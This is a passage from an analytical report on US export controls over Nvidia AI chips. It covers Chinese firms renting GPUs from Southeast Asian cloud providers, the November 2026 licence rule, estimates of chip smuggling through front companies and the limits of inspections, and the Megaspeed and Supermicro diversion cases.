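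In Southeast Asia, every purchase by a non-American provider that the previous sections could quantify was for rental to Chinese companies. The true share is probably lower, because a Chinese tenant is often the reason a purchase gets into the news. A Malaysian bank renting 200 GPUs from a local provider would be unlikely to make the news. American cloud companies also take much of the region's data-centre space, as Kenanga's account of the Malaysian builders showed. So Chinese demand seems to dominate among the region's neoclouds, but not in its data centres as a whole.

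### Which of these rentals were lawful?

Lawyers generally considered the rentals that began before November 2026 lawful under the rules at the time. The House committee, which wanted to ban such rentals, wrote in April 2026 that restrictions on cloud access to advanced chips were "non-existent". Tan wrote in May that the rentals were legal even in data centres in the United States.

BIS's later claim about "exclusive or primary" remote users most threatens deals like INF Tech's, where the provider bought chips for one Chinese tenant. It could also affect Aolani and Tencent's Japanese supplier. Tan undercuts the claim, though, by saying BIS has the authority to restrict foreign clouds through conditions on chip exports but hasn't used it. A lawful rental contract wouldn't excuse smuggling, so whether anyone diverted chips that Megaspeed bought is a separate question.

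In a new deal such as GMI Cloud's with Tencent, however, the chips would now need a licence because Tencent will use them, even if GMI Cloud qualifies for the exemption for American companies in Thailand.

### Buying at home, renting abroad or buying smuggled chips

A Chinese company that wants advanced Nvidia chips on its own premises can in principle buy H200s under licence. Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from these sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. In the previous quarter, the sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), citing Nvidia's quarterly report. On 17 November, Kress told investors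 that Nvidia had stopped these shipments and left them out of its forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether they would resume.

Beijing has restricted the same trade because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Reuters reports that several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November, while around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. At $35,000 each, those 600,000 chips would cost $21 billion, about six times what Nvidia seems to have earned from licensed sales since they began. Nvidia may not have booked most of those chips as sales, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

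Chinese companies' other lawful options in China are weaker. The House committee describes sales of the L20 and L2, which Nvidia designed to fall just below US limits, as relatively small. It calls Huawei's best AI chip comparable to the H100, but US officials expected Huawei to make no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* argues that a 25% US charge on licensed chips pushed Chinese labs towards renting. The charge probably wasn't decisive. On a $35,000 chip it adds $8,750, about five months' rent for an H100 at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour. A company that keeps its chips for four years would hardly choose to rent on that basis. The bigger advantage of renting was access to Blackwell chips that no Chinese company could lawfully buy.

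Smuggled Blackwells are expensive, but their price per GPU is unclear. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million in early November. That is $350,000 per GPU if a rack means one eight-GPU server, or $87,500 if it holds four servers. Renting a B300 for three years at late November's index price would cost about $189,000, so a smuggled GPU would be much more expensive than renting at the higher price and cheaper at the lower one. Tencent's 2025 contract cost $80,000 per GPU, slightly less than the lower of those two prices.

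| | Licensed H200s in China | Renting abroad | Smuggled chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest models | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Who controls the machines | The company | The provider | The company, probably without Nvidia's support |
| Where the data is | In China | On a foreign provider's servers | In China |
| What the US can cut off | Future deliveries | Chips already in use, as well as new ones | Future supply, if it catches the smugglers |

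Data security affects whether Chinese companies rent GPUs and where. Cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan points out that they have the technical means to do so. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer clouds in third countries to American ones because the US government can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. A company training a commercial chatbot may accept the risk of being monitored, but a defence contractor would presumably want its own machines.

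Long rental contracts made sense when losing access seemed unlikely, but that risk is now a strong reason not to rent. A company that bought 10,000 H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping still has them, while one that rented 10,000 B200s may lose access to all of them if its provider fails to get a licence by February 2027.

### Does renting replace smuggling or help it?

If Tencent can lawfully rent 15,000 B200s in Japan, it has little reason to buy them from smugglers in Shenzhen. Renting should therefore reduce the demand for smuggled chips, and the events of early November fit this argument. Nvidia had begun telling its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026). The instruction was verbal, applied to new contracts, and may not have been mandatory. Within days,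 Downing reported a surge in black-market prices. Buyers who could no longer rent may have turned to smugglers and pushed prices up, but servers had also become more expensive everywhere that year.

Smuggling continued while renting was unrestricted. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that their data shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the 2.1 kilowatts per GPU assumed earlier, that is about 700,000 GPUs. According to Business Today, the investment bank Jefferies estimates that as many as 240,000 may have been diverted. Even the lower estimate exceeds the 139,000 GPUs in the best-documented rentals. Renting might still have reduced smuggling, but there is no direct way to measure whether it did.

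Part of the explanation is that renting abroad suits internet companies that don't care where their computing power is, but not buyers who need the computers in China. Reuters found more than $3 billion of AI projects inside China designed around Nvidia's H100, H200 and H800, some of them only planned, according to Business Today's *Jensen Huang exit*. The developers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. A province that builds a computing centre wants the computers in the province, so renting in Johor wouldn't help. Some of these projects could have used licensed H200s, but there was no comparable arrangement for the H100 and H800.

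The opposite claim is that renting helps smugglers by building up companies and contacts they can use. A Chinese tenant's commitment gives a small provider money, a purchase history with Nvidia and a credible reason to order thousands of GPUs, all of which a smuggler would want. Aivres appears in both the INF Tech and Aolani deals, so the same intermediaries do sometimes connect Chinese tenants with new buyers in the region. But neither deal involved sending chips to China. The main evidence for the claim is Megaspeed, which rented to Chinese companies and is under investigation for smuggling. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and one company can't show how often renting leads to diversion.

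Renting also makes it harder to divert the chips that tenants are using. A tenant who pays for 15,000 GPUs in Malaysia will notice if 5,000 disappear, and will probably complain sooner than an inspector would. The diversion risk comes from GPUs that a provider bought beyond what its contracts required, or that have lost their tenants.

Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that one seller had listed its Nvidia chips because of the November rule, and that sellers had floated deals for thousands of B300s, Kasanmascheff reports. Many of these chips had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. A reseller in Malaysia now needs a licence to sell to another local company, which leaves fewer lawful buyers. A vendor in Shenzhen has said that he sells to Russians and Iranians as well as Chinese buyers, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia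 B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Large Chinese companies probably smuggled less while they could rent GPUs abroad, but ending rentals abruptly encourages diversion because it leaves both idle chips and unmet demand.

### What happened to the boom in November 2026

Nvidia also stopped sales that didn't serve Chinese tenants. It told manufacturing partners such as Dell and Supermicro not to ship servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, according to three people quoted in a Financial Times story republished by CNA. Nobody knew whether the halt was temporary. An executive at a cloud provider complained that the 90-day period for getting a licence had already started and that BIS hadn't explained how to apply.

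Companies that sell Nvidia's chips also went further than the rule. They told neoclouds that they wouldn't supply GPUs if the neocloud rented any capacity to Chinese companies, CNBC reported, citing two people. Nvidia's own limit had been 50% (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Under the rule, a provider could still rent a few hundred B200s to a Chinese company without a licence if it had other customers and already had the chips. The sellers' condition seems to rule out even that, probably because it is easier to ask for no Chinese customers than to check how much computing power each one gets.

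Lenders reacted just as quickly. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, a Bloomberg story, describes four loans in trouble:

- Bridge Data Centres wanted $6.6 billion. ByteDance uses its Malaysian sites, and some lenders delayed their decisions.
- Aolani wanted $480 million for chips that ByteDance would use. Several banks were reconsidering.
- Digital Halo wanted $372 million for a Malaysian data centre that serves Alibaba and other customers. One bank dropped out.
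- GMI Cloud wanted $300 million for the chips in Thailand. At least one fund declined.

Together they total about $7.8 billion, and no one had reported a cancellation by 29 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*. But some bankers internally described Aolani's loan as dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, while Aolani said it was working with regulators to proceed under the new rule.

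Only $780 million of the total, lent to Aolani and GMI Cloud, was specifically for chips. Bridge, which accounts for 85% of the total, rents out buildings and power, and Digital Halo's loan is also for a data centre. At $62,500 each, $780 million would buy about 12,500 GPUs. That is a large number for providers in the region, but the sum is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Malaysia has approved for data centres.

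Banks were already worried about this risk in the months before the rule, when they asked for higher upfront payments and large termination fees on loans for chips that Chinese companies would use. Under the proposed terms of its loan, GMI Cloud would have had to repay everything early if the US government put Tencent on a restricted list. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added US export-control terms to Bridge's loan. But lenders kept lending, and data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region borrowed about $49 billion between 2023 and November 2026. Nobody has published how much of that depends on Chinese tenants.

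The damage went beyond loans. DayOne Data Centers, whose biggest customer is ByteDance, paused its US stock market listing. SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that had been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Among the tenants, Tencent's president said that losing access could make a future model take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre target.

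The rules may have little effect on Nvidia's revenue. Jefferies forecast that they could cut its data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, but Kress expected no effect because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress has an interest in reassuring investors, but the shortage makes her argument plausible. If she is right, Nvidia will sell the same chips to other customers, and providers in Malaysia and Thailand will bear most of the loss.

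### How much a few weeks can reveal about local demand

Shipments to the four countries in late November can't show how many local customers there are, because Nvidia stopped all orders, whether from a Thai university or a neocloud serving ByteDance. Lenders' reactions are more informative because lenders treated loans differently depending on the tenant. Several neoclouds apparently had no other customers that a bank would accept in place of the Chinese one, at least at short notice.

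The providers' search for new tenants supports the same conclusion. Jain, the head of Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg in the interview that The Business Times republished that providers that had relied on Chinese customers were looking to the United States. If companies in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur had been waiting for GPUs, the providers could have rented to them. But Jain runs a New York exchange, so he would hear more about American deals than local ones. Rents were also still high, and local firms that couldn't match what ByteDance paid in 2025 might become customers if prices fall. A hospital group or a bank might need most of a year to budget for renting GPUs.

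Not every stalled deal depended on Chinese tenants or on the rule. Zankore, an Indonesian AI cloud company backed by Indosat, Nokia and Nvidia, had planned to place a $3.1 billion loan with other lenders by the end of October, before BIS announced anything. It missed that date, and the five banks that had underwritten the loan still held it in December, according to *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026). Unfinished contract terms and the new export controls were both delaying the placement.

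Zankore is the closest thing Indonesia has to a large provider built for the regional market, and its $3.1 billion loan shows how uncertain its customer base was. Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity that Zankore couldn't sell for six years, up to 100 megawatts. At 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, that is about 48,000 GPUs, nearly all of the roughly 50,000 that the loan could pay for. Nvidia supports American neoclouds in similar ways, so this doesn't prove that Indonesian demand is weak, but the banks were lending against Nvidia's promise more than against contracts with Indonesian customers.

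## Does growth in ordinary bulk orders make diversion easier?

Nvidia and the server makers can't know what a buyer will do with its GPUs, so they have to judge whether an order makes sense for that kind of company in that country. Grunewald and Aird gave the example of tiny companies in Laos that suddenly place major orders for H100s. Nvidia might then check the buyers more strictly or alert BIS, which could investigate or send an inspector. The same order from a mid-size cloud provider in Japan would probably go through after routine checks.

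Growth in lawful bulk orders can help smugglers because a large order gradually stops being a warning sign to sellers who have approved many like it. After the sale, officials also have more sites to inspect, usually with the same staff. Grunewald and Aird thought BIS lacked the resources to look closely at most cloud providers in South and Southeast Asia and rarely investigated without an obvious red flag.

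As ordinary bulk orders grow, a seller can have good reason to check each one less closely. Suppose a country has 5 bulk buyers and 2 of them are fronts. A seller that investigates one buyer at random has a 40% chance of picking a front. If the country later has 100 bulk buyers and still only 2 fronts, the chance is 2%, and nearly every investigation costs money and annoys an honest customer. The two fronts can still divert as many chips as before.

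This assumes that sellers screen orders by size and destination. If a seller instead requires every bulk buyer to prove that it has tenants and a power supply, more orders won't make the check less effective, though checking them all will take more time.

### Which countries offer the best cover?

Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers would find chips easiest to obtain where sellers expect high demand. They ranked weak rule of law second, followed by a government that favours China or is neutral between China and the West, and then a large number of Chinese speakers. A country with weak rule of law is less likely to shut down front companies, a government close to Beijing has less reason to enforce US rules, and a shared language makes it easier to recruit local staff.

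The table gives the 2022 figures used for the last three factors. The corruption rank is out of 180 countries, with 1st the least corrupt. The view of China is the favourable share minus the unfavourable share in an opinion poll.

| Country | Corruption rank | View of China | Many Chinese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5th | 0 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 27th | +24 | No |
| Malaysia | 61st | +5 | Yes |
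| Vietnam | 77th | −30 | No |
| Thailand | 101st | +34 | No |
| Indonesia | 110th | +28 | No |

Much of the public evidence of diversion since then concerns Malaysia and Singapore, including the gap in Malaysia's trade records and a Singapore fraud case over $390 million of servers. Neither country has the weakest rule of law in the table or the warmest view of China. They are the only two with many Chinese speakers, the lowest-ranked factor. But they also have the region's data centres and some of its busiest ports, so language may have little to do with the diversion. Singapore also prosecutes, which makes cases public, while diversion through a country that never investigates would leave no court record.

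Japan is a harder test of whether demand matters most, because its poll score was −71 and its government works closely with Washington. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that merchants in Japan, Malaysia and Indonesia regularly sent Nvidia chips and Supermicro machines to Hong Kong, and that these then went on to Shenzhen. If the report is right, large ordinary demand can outweigh the other factors, which supports ranking demand first. However, the report relies on people in the trade, and the merchants may have moved only small batches.

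Other evidence suggests that local demand matters less than the ranking implies. Grunewald and Fist count only 300 AI companies founded in all of Southeast Asia between 2013 and 2024, against 394 in Germany, and argue that the region can't have needed all the chips Nvidia sold through Singapore, which accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Singapore's sales figures are a poor guide to where chips go, but Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia when local companies could hardly have used that many GPUs. Chinese tenants could have used them, and renting to Chinese tenants was an accepted business at the time. A provider can therefore justify a bulk order by pointing to tenants from anywhere, so the cover that worried Grunewald and Aird can appear before a country has much of an AI industry.

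### Many small orders or a few big ones

Grunewald and Aird described two ways determined smugglers might obtain large numbers of Nvidia GPUs in 2025. They assumed that the shortage had eased, that BIS had no new tools against chip smuggling, and that people linked to the Chinese state were seriously attempting it. Their estimates are therefore higher than their best guess of what would happen.

In one scenario, many shell companies place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. Grunewald and Aird started from 21 distributors in ten countries and assumed that this number would grow by a factor of 1.7. They also assumed that 60% of distributors would be supplying shell companies at any time, and that each of these would supply three shells, each buying 100 GPUs a year. They estimated a median of 1,500 smuggled GPUs, with a 95% interval from 10 to 190,000. Multiplying the inputs they give yields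 about 6,300, even after a 2% loss on the way, so their model presumably uses some inputs differently from how the text describes.

A shell company that buys 100 GPUs can pose as an insurer, a biotech company or a trading firm, so it does not need growth in cloud orders to make its own order look normal. More distributors with more stock would still help it.

In the other scenario, smugglers use the front companies described earlier. They set up a few real cloud providers in rented data-centre space, order in bulk and send most of the GPUs to China. Grunewald and Aird estimate that each front would cost about $2.4 million a year to run, which is less than 1% of the $280 million price of 8,000 H100s. Suspicion, rather than overheads, would be the main limit on the number of fronts.

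The median case is easy to rebuild. Two fronts buy 8,000 GPUs each in a year, divert 80% of them, and lose 2% on the way:

2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500

Grunewald and Aird report a median of 14,000, with a 95% interval from 900 to 210,000 and a 33% chance of more than 25,000. Most of the gap comes from rounding. They give the number of fronts as "about 2", but the geometric midpoint of their range is 2.4.

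The next table shows which inputs matter. In each row, one input moves to the ends of its 95% range while the others stay at the values above.

| Input | Middle value | 95% range | GPUs reaching China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fronts operating at a time | 2 | 0.4 to 14 | 2,500 to 88,000 |
| GPUs each buys in a year | 8,000 | 1,000 to 60,000 | 1,600 to 94,000 |
| Share diverted | 80% | 40% to 99% | 6,300 to 15,500 |
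| Share that arrives | 98% | 88% to 99.9% | 11,300 to 12,800 |

If the inputs vary independently, order size accounts for about 55% of the variance in the result, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the number of fronts for about 42%. The number of chips customs officers catch makes little difference.

Smugglers have to keep both the number of fronts and the size of their orders within what looks normal. Grunewald and Aird thought that more than about ten fronts would attract too much scrutiny, and that each would keep its orders small enough to stay out of the news. Grunewald and Fist later assumed instead that smugglers would control no more than a quarter of a country's cloud providers, so a country with 40 providers could have up to ten fronts. They counted about ten providers in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam.

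Suppose the number of honest providers doubles and each orders twice as many GPUs. If the fronts also double in number and order size, four of them buy 16,000 GPUs each, and about 50,000 of those GPUs reach China. Honest purchases have also quadrupled, so smugglers take the same share of a larger market. Their share would rise only if checks weakened as the market grew.

### The 2025 estimate

Grunewald and Fist modelled the same two routes for 2024. Their median of about 140,000 smuggled chips covers both routes, but an appendix gives the ranges they assumed for cloud providers: one to ten fronts, orders of 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs per front, and diversion of 40% to 99%. Three fronts that each bought 32,000 GPUs and diverted three-quarters of them would send 72,000 to China, about five times the 2023 median for this route. Using the lowest value in every range gives 4,000, compared with 900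 at the low end of the 2023 interval.

Typical orders in these ranges are about four times as large as in 2023. Grunewald and Fist chose the upper limit based on which orders had made the news, and by 2024 large US companies were attracting attention for orders of hundreds of thousands of chips. Choosing the limit this way assumes the camouflage argument is true, so neither the 2023 estimate nor the newer ranges can be evidence for it.

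They also gave only a 20% chance that anyone used the cloud-provider route on a large scale in 2024, compared with 95% for small orders through shell companies. This time they modelled the shell route from sales in China, with 38 to 150 vendors each selling 17 to 1,000 banned GPUs a month. At middle values of 75 vendors and 130 GPUs each, sales would total about 117,000 a year, nearly 80 times the 2023 median for shell companies. If that is even roughly right, smugglers obtained large numbers of GPUs without posing as bulk buyers, and growth in cloud providers' orders would add a second smuggling problem to the existing one.

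### Ten inspections among a hundred buyers

If the number of inspections stays the same, growth in the number of bulk buyers makes fronts harder to catch. Suppose BIS can make ten visits a year to bulk buyers in some country, and two of those buyers are fronts. If there are five buyers, inspectors can visit each of them twice. If there are 100 and inspectors choose ten at random, the chance of missing both fronts is (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 81%, and the chance of visiting both is below 1%.

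It would take 30 visits to have an even chance of reaching one of the fronts, and 69 for a 90% chance. Ten random visits a year for five years would have about a 65% chance of reaching at least one, if the fronts stayed in business that long. By then, the fronts could have sent more than 60,000 GPUs to China at the rate in the 2023 scenario.

Ten visits is probably an overestimate for a single country. BIS's export control officers made about 1,000 checks in 49 countries in 2021, or roughly 20 per country, and these covered every kind of controlled good. Grunewald and Fist note that one officer is responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

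Grunewald and Aird also point out that a front has a working data centre with some GPUs and paying customers, so an inspector may find nothing wrong. If a visit exposes a front only half the time, the 19% falls to about 10%. In one reported case, a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre just so the servers would be there when Nvidia's staff visited.

Officials could improve on the odds in the example by using records to choose which buyers to visit, instead of choosing at random. If records narrowed the 100 buyers to 20 suspicious ones, including both fronts, ten visits among those 20 would have a 76% chance of reaching at least one front. Market growth also produces more records to compare.

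Officials could sample chips instead of buyers. Grunewald and Aird proposed a register of exported chips from which BIS would pick some at random and ask the owners to produce them. They calculated that a sample of 500 would be enough to rule out, with 90% confidence, that 10,000 chips had gone missing from a stock of 1 million, and that a stock of 10 million would need a sample of 4,600. Those samples would give about 99% confidence, and about 230 and 2,300 would be enough for 90%. Either way, if the stock grows tenfold, the sample must also grow about tenfold to detect the same number of missing chips. If smuggling grew in proportion to the stock, the sample wouldn't have to grow.

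### Why bulk buyers may be harder to use for smuggling

A bulk buyer is easier to watch than a hundred small ones because it usually has to deal with Nvidia, not just a distributor. A large cluster's electricity use can also reveal diversion. By the earlier estimate, 8,000 B300s need about 17 megawatts, so a front company that had diverted 80% of them would need only about 3.4, and its landlord would see this on the meter. If growth moves buyers from distributors to direct contracts, Nvidia could know more about where its chips are.

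Smugglers who run several fronts also risk exposing one through another. Grunewald and Aird point out that customers might notice that two providers have the same documentation or website design. They thought there was perhaps a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the volume exceeding 25,000 chips a year, because news reports and intelligence also reveal cases.

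An established provider has a business to protect too. The 8,000-GPU provider described earlier could earn $223 million a year at November 2025 rents. Its GPUs cost $62,500 each. If it sold 1,000 of them to smugglers at $87,500 each, the lower reading of the black-market price in November 2026, it would gain about $25 million, too little to justify risking its loans and its place in Nvidia's queue. At the higher reading, $350,000 each, it would gain about $288 million, more than a year's income. Whether honest providers start selling to smugglers therefore depends partly on how badly Chinese buyers want the chips.

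The threat of losing future supply also deters only companies that expect to receive more chips. After Nvidia stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026, a provider there had less to lose by selling the servers it already had. Smugglers who set up a front company never have much to lose. If BIS shut the company down, they would lose part of the start-up cost, but the chips already in China would stay there.

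Tenants limit diversion more directly. If a provider rents out 90% of its 8,000 GPUs, it can divert at most 800 without breaking a contract. Eight such providers would have to divert all their spare GPUs to match one front company that diverts 6,400. Bulk orders that follow signed rental contracts therefore add much less risk than orders placed in the hope of finding customers, unless the tenant is part of the scheme.

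These points suggest that as the market grows, the share of chips diverted could fall while the number diverted rises. Suppose a country goes from 5 bulk buyers, including 2 fronts, to 100, including 6 fronts, and each buyer purchases 8,000 GPUs a year. The share reaching China would drop from 31% to under 5%, but the number would triple from about 12,500 to about 37,600.

People can reasonably disagree about which figure matters. Grunewald and Aird judged that 25,000 of the latest chips a year would sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for about five years, and by that measure the larger market is clearly worse. But if the controls are meant to keep Chinese labs behind American ones, smuggled computing power should be compared with what American labs have. If the number of smuggled chips tripled while American capacity grew tenfold, Chinese labs would fall further behind. That would do little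 to prevent uses that need only a modest number of chips, such as adapting an existing model for weapons work.

### When growth raises the risk

For diversion, the number of buyers matters more than the number of GPUs. Officials have one company to check if a single telecoms operator orders 20,000 GPUs, but ten sets of owners and tenants to check if ten new companies order 2,000 each. With many new buyers, a seller also soon gets used to orders from companies it has never heard of. Growth through new companies is closer to the 2023 forecast and more useful to a smuggler, especially where those companies buy before they have tenants.

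Growth in bulk orders adds less risk when the capacity to check them grows too, and this hadn't happened by 2025. BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and Grunewald and Fist found that the budget had shrunk in real terms while the agency's duties had multiplied. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

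The licence requirement in the November 2026 rule makes it harder to hide diversion among ordinary orders in the five countries it names, because BIS has to decide on most non-American buyers individually. A front can't get through just because its order looks routine to Nvidia. But officials may also start to rely on precedent if they have hundreds of applications. Grunewald and Aird had suggested saving reviewers' time by requiring licences only for large orders, such as those above 100 or 1,000 chips. The rule has no such minimum, so tiny orders may take up time that BIS could spend on a new cloud provider's order for 5,000 GPUs.

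Outside those countries, buyers who need no licence can still hide diversion among ordinary bulk orders. Japan probably offers the most cover because bulk orders are already common there, although a front company would have to operate under a government with good reason to help BIS. A neighbour of Malaysia that is outside the rule offers less cover today. If providers move there to avoid the licence requirement, a sudden wave of orders will look suspicious at first, but large orders may seem normal after a year or two of lawful purchases.

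## How much diversion through cloud providers has been found?

By early December 2026, the largest suspected case of diversion through a cloud provider, Megaspeed's, had led to a criminal investigation but no verdict. Most of the public record on diversion consists of claims by prosecutors, officials or reporters that no court has tested. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, but no trial verdicts have been reported in the biggest cases.

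### Megaspeed, from its founding to the US blacklist

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state-backed investors, according to a New York Times investigation that Shilov summarises in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In 2024 it committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia GPUs over the next year. Cheong and Liang (2026) report in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* that Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

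Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding and November 2025. These are Bloomberg's figures, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many chips smugglers have taken into China. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

Alibaba supplied some of the money. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals worth $13.3 billion from Megaspeed's internal records (republished by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026). One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, for 615 computing systems. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million a system. Indosat's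 GB200 racks cost about $3.1 million each, so the systems are probably racks of 72 GPUs. In that case, the two entries cover about 76,000 GPUs if they don't overlap.

The $13.3 billion is almost three times the value of Megaspeed's reported imports, probably because it combines equipment orders with deposits, loans and data-centre agreements. It also includes about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The records don't identify who used the computing power or show any hardware reaching China.

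The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments that Hindustan Times summarises in *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. BIS agents and Singapore officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department later took over the case.

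Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, allegedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell decision. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* attributes this claim to The New York Times and includes Nvidia's response that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed. The Times also reported that Commerce stopped its own investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents running it. TNW's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports* repeats the report about Commerce but says TNW couldn't verify it.

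Singapore had opened a separate investigation in February 2025. A year later, its police concluded that they had too little evidence that the former chief executive had made false declarations about server purchases, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role at Megaspeed and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people, and want to know whether servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere else.

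Malaysia's trade ministry is also checking whether Speedmatrix illegally re-exported AI chips. Malaysia requires no permit to import the chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to re-export them. After reports that the ministry had cleared Speedmatrix, the ministry said its visits to the company's data centres were routine and had not cleared anyone, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

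On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can therefore list a company without showing that it has diverted any chips.

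Megaspeed says it obeys all export control laws, and in November it hired a US law firm to inventory all its GPUs. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Nvidia says it follows the government's lists of prohibited buyers and is cooperating with congressional investigations. House Democrats have begun to examine whether Nvidia influenced how Commerce handled the case.

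### What the missing 50,000 GPUs prove

Bloomberg counted 136,000 GPUs and Nvidia catalogued 86,000, a difference of 50,000. The difference doesn't prove that any of the GPUs went to China, or even that Megaspeed doesn't know where they are.

Some of them could be at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, since Megaspeed has subsidiaries in several countries and its records mention projects in Thailand and Indonesia. Others may have arrived after Nvidia's count or been waiting in a warehouse for a data centre with enough power. Megaspeed could also have lawfully sold some to another company in Malaysia.

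The number of imported GPUs may be wrong too. Bloomberg's figures imply about $34,000 per GPU, which would be cheap for Blackwell servers. Indosat's GB200 racks cost about $43,000 per GPU, and at that price $4.6 billion would buy 106,000 GPUs, leaving a gap of only 20,000. But Megaspeed also bought older, cheaper chips, and if Bloomberg counted GPUs directly from shipping records, its count doesn't depend on the price.

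These explanations become less convincing for all 50,000 GPUs as time passes. At 2.1 kilowatts each, they would need about 105 megawatts, roughly 50% more than the 68.4 megawatts that Bridge Data Centres had set aside for Megaspeed in Malaysia. Megaspeed should be able to identify a site that large, since it would have a landlord and an electricity bill. Few companies would leave about $1.7 billion of hardware in storage for a year while GPU rental prices were rising. The law firm's inventory could settle much of this if Megaspeed lets investigators see it.

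The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade records is consistent with diversion, but it isn't evidence about Megaspeed in particular, because the gap could include GPUs diverted by another company as easily as Megaspeed's missing ones.

### Supermicro's servers and the buyer in Southeast Asia

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to send servers to China without licences. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia, which they call "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say it couldn't have stored or used all the servers it ordered, and that most of them went to China, many through brokers. The amount they expressly say was diverted is smaller, at least $510 million in a few weeks of April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker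 pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He thereby admitted the conspiracy and his part in it, but not the $2.5 billion figure. His plea doesn't settle the charges against the co-founder, who hasn't pleaded guilty, or the sales manager, who is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and an independent review found that its current senior management didn't know of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

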